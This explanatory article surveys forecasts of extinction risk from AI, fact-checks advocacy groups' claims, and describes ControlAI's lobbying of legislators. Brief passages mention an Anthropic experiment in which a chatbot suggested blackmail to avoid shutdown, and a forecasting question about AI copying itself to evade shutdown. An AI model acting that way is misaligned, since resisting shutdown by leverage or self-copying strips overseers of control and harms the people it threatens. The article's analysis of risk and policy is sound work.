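| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The figures in the second row include nuclear war, disease and natural disasters as well as AI, so the experts' 6% is twice their estimate for AI alone. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction, even if some people survived.

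Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe, about twice the chance they gave AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a fifth of the chance they gave AI. Dividing the median extinction forecasts by the median catastrophe forecasts suggests, roughly, that they expected one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The nuclear figure fits RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons.

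Different expectations about how soon advanced AI will arrive explain part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or something equally transformative, existed by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Some of the rise may come from the wording, because the new question didn't require AI to be the cause.

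### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely on distant questions because they were less likely to be embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were. The same explanation could apply to sceptics, who are just as unlikely to be embarrassed by a forecast about 2100.

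Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One person often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another doubted that written comments were a good way to discuss such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

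Participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A collapse meant fewer than a million people, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes many kinds of disempowerment. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after deciding that it included some probability of an AI takeover that didn't meet the definition.

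The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response to AI risk as the reason. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

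### Which questions divided them?

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates of the danger. A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as important, since an event that almost certainly won't happen is unlikely to change anyone's mind. The "if yes" and "if no" figures in the table are each group's median estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe.

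| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | If yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | If yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
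| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction are in prospect | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

The question in the top row was among the best for bringing the two sides together, but for a typical pair its answer would narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so the events of the 2020s might narrow the gap more than the answer to any one question. But a sceptic whose estimates are consistent can't expect to move far. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a one-in-ten chance to later putting it at 1% or more, because a higher chance would imply a present estimate above 0.1%.

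Both groups said that their estimates of the danger would hardly change if AI solved novel mathematical problems, as the study defined them, by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance, and the sceptics gave it 20%. AI has since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so a forecaster from either group could be very surprised by the results of 2026 and still give nearly the same estimate of extinction risk.

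The two groups agreed on a weak form of the extinction argument's first premise. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

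The two groups also disagreed about catastrophes that some people would survive. The concerned group gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps and little direct evidence. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent humans arrived.

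### How accurate were the short-term forecasts?

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
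|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected an Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. These four misses are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got them all wrong. But they fit a longer pattern, since forecasters also underestimated AI in contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran for 2021 and 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

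Although the experts did better on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts overestimated by more than the superforecasters how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

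FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Neither side's accuracy so far is therefore a reason to trust its forecast of extinction.

People who are worried about AI can also make good short-term forecasts. Epoch AI analysed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for the top AI score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Their forecasts about revenue and public opinion were less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, about half the true figure, and they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important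 problem. They were forecasting only about a year ahead, so their benchmark forecasts can't fairly be compared with the tournament's.

### What forecasters said in 2026

Participants in the tournament made their forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May.

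Superforecasters have revised their views more than experts have. In mid-2025, they most often expected AI to be a "technology of the decade" by 2040, as important as credit cards. Nine months later, they most often chose "technology of the century", like electricity. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected.

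The experts and the superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100. The panel's definition requires a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert sees an even chance that it comes by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts' two answers together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

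Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. The panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. METR reported a result of just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The next survey, in May and June, covered deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe on that scale in two scenarios.

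| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Experts attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the total risk in the slow scenario.

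These figures are all conditional on how fast AI improves, and none is a probability of extinction. Even in the rapid world, the panel's 10% is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without any condition. This suggests the tournament's experts were unusually worried, though four years of new evidence may also have changed some minds.

Superforecasters are now more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

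### What can a short-term record show about extinction?

Forecasters do best where they can count similar events, which they can do for plagues but not for civilisations that built superintelligence. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that past centuries suggest about a 20% chance of a catastrophic plague by 2100. The tournament's experts said 8% and its superforecasters 4%, and he finds both reasonable because medicine has improved.

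The long time span also makes extinction risk hard to forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts forecast some slow-moving political trends. The experts' 25-year forecasts still beat a simple extrapolation, but were much less accurate than their two-year forecasts. A forecast for 2100 is three times as distant, and human extinction has never happened.

Agreement between forecasters doesn't make them right either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 241 language models gave a median estimate of 10%, with nine in ten between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the paper also notes that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably not judging independently.

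Waiting won't settle the question either, because nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not cause extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 97%. If someone trusts both groups equally now and AI has not caused extinction by 2100, they should then be only 50.7% confident that the superforecasters had the better estimate.

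The tournament is therefore good evidence that careful people can study the case for extinction and remain unconvinced, but weak evidence that the true risk is 0.38% rather than 3%, particularly because the superforecasters gave such low probabilities to the AI progress that followed. They still considered the danger important. Even a 0.38% risk amounts to about 31 million expected deaths. When FRI asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

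## What do campaigns tell the public, and is it accurate?

Campaigners' claims about extinction usually start from something an expert said. An expert's forecast includes an outcome, a date and often a condition, but a petition or short video has little room for these details, so campaigners have to leave some out. Most of the inaccuracies come from dropping a date or a condition, or from attributing one person's statement to many people.

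### The groups and their demands

| Group | What it is | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | American research and advocacy nonprofit | That the world treat extinction risk from AI as a priority |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit dating from 2014 | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| ControlAI | British nonprofit | A prohibition on superintelligence everywhere |
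| MIRI | Research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded | An international agreement to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades |
| PauseAI | Protest movement that began in 2023 | A treaty to pause the most powerful AI systems until developers can show they are safe |
| Food & Water Watch | American environmental group | That Congress pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Care2 | Petition website | Binding federal laws on AI safety |

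Food & Water Watch and Care2 began campaigning on extinction risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a letter for supporters to send to Congress, also criticizes "dirty AI data centers", which fits the group's older work on water and climate. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition with more than 29,000 signatures, calls for safety testing and transparency but not for a ban. People who accept the same warning can therefore support quite different policies.

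Some groups pay media creators to cover AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one video it paid another creator to make with it had 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Creators who take the money don't always share the groups' fears. Hank Green, whose science channel SciShow ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

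Competition for views also affects what the videos emphasise. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

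On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The first signatories listed are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than 100 professors of AI also signed, as did Bill Gates and a member of Congress, but Meta's leaders did not.

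The center wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a somewhat lower bar than greatly outperforming the best humans at nearly all of them.

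Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names no head of a leading AI company among the signatories.

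The 2025 statement doesn't mention extinction. Hardin lists extinction last among the dangers, after job losses, lost freedoms and threats to national security. Signing the statement therefore shows that someone wants superintelligence held back, but not that they expect it to kill anyone.

Signatories also disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". The wording supports reading it as a ban with conditions for lifting it. Since nobody can meet the safety condition today, both signatories' readings would have much the same effect for now.

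In a March 2023 letter, the institute had asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. AI companies largely ignored the letter, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025).

### How campaigners make the case

Lists of eminent names are good evidence that serious experts hold a view, but poor evidence of how many do, because nobody publishes the names of those who declined to sign. The signatories of the 2025 list also vary in expertise. Hinton's signature is some evidence about the technology, while Prince Harry's and Steve Bannon's are evidence of the campaign's political reach.

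Campaigners also use company leaders' own words against them. Food & Water Watch quotes Altman as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei as saying he hadn't fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like. Then it calls the same people reckless. This is consistent, because a reckless person can still give an accurate warning. But Amodei's remark is about the speed of progress, not extinction, and how much weight either admission deserves depends on whether the speaker had something to lose by making it.

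The comparison with nuclear war can mean that the two dangers deserve similar attention, are similarly likely, or would be similarly bad. The signatories of the 2023 statement endorsed only the claim about attention. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction but less likely to cause a global catastrophe, so calling the dangers equally likely would misstate their view. Campaigners also use the comparison to suggest a remedy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI.

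A single probability is easier to remember than an argument, and it looks like a measurement. Axios points out that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds, and people who give a figure for "doom" don't all mean the same outcome. Headlines that quote a figure rarely include either caveat.

Many campaigners also contrast superintelligence with useful, specialised AI. Hardin's announcement calls for "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education, and several of the signatories it quotes make the same distinction. This lets people support a ban without opposing medical research. The distinction works best for narrow systems, such as a program that predicts protein shapes. It is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because companies are trying to develop the same models that now write software and prove theorems into superintelligence. A ban might therefore prevent some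 of the benefits that campaigners promise to keep.

### Five campaign claims, checked

In this table, a claim is *accurate* if the evidence supports it as worded, *stretched* if the evidence supports only a weaker claim, and *wrong* if the evidence doesn't support it.

| Who makes the claim | Claim | What the evidence supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Top experts call AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war" | They asked for it to be a priority "alongside" nuclear war | Stretched |
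| ControlAI | "No method exists to contain or control" a superintelligence | Nobody has shown one, and a leading Anthropic researcher says the company has no plan yet | Accurate |
| Food & Water Watch | "Top AI scientists" put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10% | One Anthropic scientist gave that figure, for the next ten years | Stretched |
| Care2 | "Anthropic researchers" warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030 | One researcher, who had just resigned, gave that date | Stretched |
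| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" | 5% of people in a poll supported unregulated development | Wrong |

The first claim is the headline on ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, but the exaggeration is older. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) used the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". News outlets used similar words, as in Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. The one-sentence statement that the experts signed doesn't compare the size of the two risks, so the organisers overstated it on the day they released it.

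ControlAI's claim about control is accurate partly because the group defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". If no nation can match a system's power, then almost by definition no nation can contain it. The claim also has support that doesn't depend on this definition. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

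The 10% figure also comes from Hubinger, who wrote that he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. Food & Water Watch's letter correctly attributes the figure to one Anthropic scientist but omits the ten-year time frame, which makes the estimate sound milder than it is.

The introduction above the letter exaggerates by attributing one scientist's estimate to several. Food & Water Watch could have cited others in support. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. But more than half put it lower, so readers will be misled if they take "top AI scientists" to mean the field as a whole.

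Care2's claim about 2030 comes closest to being accurate of the three stretched claims. Coxon, a former researcher, wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and "by 2030" is a fair paraphrase. Two current researchers broadly backed Coxon, but neither gave that date. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, though Hubinger's own estimate runs to 2036. Their colleague Samuel Marks said it could happen "in the next few years", but he was talking about extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

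The petition leaves out most of Coxon's reasoning. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he criticized the companies' safety work as inadequate for the pressure they are under, not as fake. He said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they fear a competitor will move faster.

In its title, Care2 also presents Hubinger's minimum as a group's estimate, writing that "AI insiders put the odds of human extinction at 10 percent". Its claim that Congress "hasn't passed a single law" is wrong if taken literally, since the Take It Down Act of 2025 covers AI-generated intimate images. The claim is fair if Care2 means a binding law on the safety of the most advanced systems.

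Tegmark seems to have subtracted the 5% who support unregulated development from 100%. But the other 95% would include anyone who was undecided or wanted a well-regulated race. The institute's poll has a better figure for his purpose, since 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

### The same test for opponents

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative American group, wrongly says that "AI safety" groups backed by Anthropic have already spent $6 billion supporting Democrats and left-wing causes. Its own report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, gives $5.9 billion as the total that a network of donors has deployed, and puts their political giving at just over $611 million, about a tenth as much. The $6 billion figure would be right only if nearly all the donors' philanthropy counted as left-wing, but the donor at the centre of the network,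 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), spends heavily on fighting diseases such as malaria.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes a ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a new regulator has rules in place. ITIF (2026), a think tank, responded that "banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake". That description somewhat exaggerates the proposal, but it has some basis, because the pause would stop many advances for a time, and the sponsors define superintelligence broadly enough to include a system that only matches human performance across many kinds of task.

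### Is extinction talk a sales pitch?

Critics of the AI industry often argue that the companies benefit from talk of extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with tobacco companies, whose executives met in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies delay regulation by talking about a future harm, much as tobacco companies delayed it by casting doubt on a present one. In his view, talk of extinction makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can handle such a powerful technology.

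Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then didn't observe it. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Some months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril doesn't think this required a secret plan, since executives could have noticed that the message worked. But the same sequence would make sense if ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had alarmed people for good reason. The EU also still passed the Act in 2024.

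Other critics see a financial motive. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, says that warnings of doom help companies justify enormous valuations before they sell shares to the public. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the habit "doom trolling" and argues in *Dear AI Companies* that companies could build and promote very useful products without it, so the warnings are a choice. The linguist Emily Bender sees "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, company leaders reply that they are only warning people about what is coming.

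Ball's article makes the stronger charge that the industry itself "imposed" the extinction story. This is wrong about where the idea came from. By 1998, before any of today's leading AI companies existed, Good had come to expect extinction, and Ball himself cites Bostrom's 2014 book. Ball is more convincing when he says that journalists too readily assume that the people who build a technology know best what it will do.

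If companies profit from warning about AI, their warnings are weaker evidence of danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and expects company leaders to warn about a serious danger 80% of the time and a trivial one 40% of the time. Hearing a warning should raise their estimate to about 18%. If they expect leaders to warn 80% of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, their estimate should stay at 10%. The claim that the warnings are marketing can therefore be a reason to disregard them, but it is not a reason to think the danger is smaller than we thought before hearing them.

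It also doesn't affect the evidence from everyone else. Of the first 50 signatories on the 2023 statement's page, 20 are listed with a company that develops AI. Most of the other 30 are academics, including specialists in climate and nuclear weapons. Some of them may own shares in AI companies, so probably fewer than 30 have no stake. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any equity, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation.

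The campaigns' demands are the best evidence against the charge that they help AI companies get favourable regulation. A company seeking such regulation might support licences that smaller rivals couldn't afford, but it would be unlikely to ask for a law against its main project, which is what ControlAI and Food & Water Watch want. People inside the industry have asked for much less. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

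A temporary pause in AI development could suit the leading companies, which might keep selling their existing models while the pause stopped rivals from overtaking them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denies that campaigners are trying to help the companies. But he told The Washington Post that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

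### Who pays for the campaigns?

The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn are among the most influential donors to AI safety work, and both invested early in Anthropic. This is a conflict of interest, because rules that burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic would make their investments more valuable. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI accuse the AI safety movement of promoting such rules. A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce the value of their investments, so the conflict matters less for groups that want a ban than for groups that want rules Anthropic could easily meet.

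Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, attributes public distrust of AI to a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relies on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors. Her work supports the claim that funding is concentrated but doesn't show that the funding caused the distrust. A group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety also found that the public worries more about jobs and relationships than about extinction.

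The other side spends heavily too. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in a year. Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, offers influencers deals through a marketing agency, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. WIRED (2026) found that many influencers don't always disclose who funds their work. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to Public First, which plans to support candidates who favour AI safeguards.

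Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks the money on both sides has polarised the field. She says policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, which makes it harder for them to respond well.

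## How do campaign groups approach legislators?

Campaign groups also put the extinction argument to legislators directly, usually in private meetings that end with a request. ControlAI is the best-documented example because it publishes its method and many of its results. By 5 May 2026, 125 UK legislators had signed its statement about superintelligence, but in September the government rejected the ban the group wants.

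### From a cold email to a debate in Parliament

ControlAI contacts a legislator, gives a briefing, asks for a signature, encourages the signatory to speak publicly, and then supports action in Parliament. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare this process to a sales funnel. Staff count how many legislators reach each step and try to raise the share who go on to the next.

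The group knew nobody in Parliament when it started in late 2024. Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept following up on unanswered emails, since often the only reason for not replying was a full inbox. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so few offices have anyone free to read about AI.

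A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez opens by showing the legislator the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 and its list of signatories, rather than by saying that AI could kill everyone. She then explains what worries the signatories, including that nobody fully understands how AI systems work. At the end she asks the legislator to sign ControlAI's own statement.

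In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that the first signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters took a greater risk with their reputations. After 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the work became easier.

ControlAI then hopes that signatories will speak publicly. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who signed the statement, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. ControlAI counts a public declaration only if it had already briefed the speaker and the declaration mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence. By spring 2026 it had counted about 20 in the UK.

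The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. For the first debate, on 8 January, Lord Fairfax, another signatory, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. In his question, which the House of Lords Library reproduces, he cited a warning from the head of the security service MI5, so ControlAI was not the only influence on him. On 29 January peers discussed an international moratorium, and one described ControlAI's proposals, which include licensing advanced AI and banning the deliberate development of superintelligence. In March, MPs proposed emergency shutdown powers in an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft.

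### What the numbers show

The fullest figures come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this conflict of interest and say ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft.

Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

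ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the people it briefed went on to sign, up from one in three a year earlier. The rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or before it began. At 48.5%, 160 first meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 signatories must have signed in some other way. We also can't use the rate to predict how many legislators would sign if ControlAI briefed all of them, because people who accept a 45-minute meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than people who ignore the email.

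Published figures suggest the total has grown little since. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gave it as "more than 125" at the end of July.

### What does a signature commit a legislator to?

ControlAI asks for different things in different countries.

| | UK statement | Canadian statement |
|---|---|---|
| On extinction | Experts and company heads have said that reducing the risk should be a global priority | They have warned of a risk "on par with nuclear war" |
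| On superintelligence | It "would compromise national and global security" | It can "escape human oversight, and upend international stability" |
| Request | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | An international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with checks on compliance |

Neither statement has legal force or binds anyone's vote. ControlAI publishes each signatory's name, and the main downside of signing is having to defend the statement if a journalist or constituent asks about it.

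A British legislator could sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK without thinking that AI is at all likely to kill everyone. The statement reports what experts have said about extinction, but makes its own claim only about security. The binding regulation it requests could mean safety tests and licences. Baroness Berger, who according to Ahmed leads the campaign in Parliament, also wants serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. lgonza's description of the statement as "recognising AI extinction risk" goes somewhat further than its wording.

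The Canadian version, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for members of parliament, is a clear commitment to a ban. It repeats the overstated comparison with nuclear war from ControlAI's home page. It also defines superintelligence by the harm it can do rather than, as is usual, by how far it outperforms people, so the ban would not cover a system that outperformed everyone but stayed under control.

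Thirteen Canadian legislators, including Liberals and Conservatives, are on the list, and one of the thirteen signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois. ControlAI's only staff member in Canada had met about 100 lawmakers by May 2026. The Canadian list may be shorter because a ban is harder to endorse than regulation, or because the campaign there is newer.

García Martínez says the British statement was meant to build a coalition first, and conversations could then turn to prohibition. A letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, tested that plan in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked him to back a ban in the UK and pursue an international agreement. If all of them had also signed the earlier statement, about three-quarters of its Westminster signatories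 had accepted the stronger demand within months.

The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures are, but it didn't change the government's position. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

### Is ControlAI unusually successful?

In their post, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it is among the fastest and most efficient. Five of the eight are poor comparisons. Greenpeace, for example, collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors. The table shows the other three, with rates for MPs alone calculated from the post's figures.

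| Campaign | Legislators who signed | Time | All legislators per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI's rate of 94 a year includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, it recruited about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The post counts from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that she began asking parliamentarians to sign in September. Counting from September would lower the overall rate to about 75 a year.

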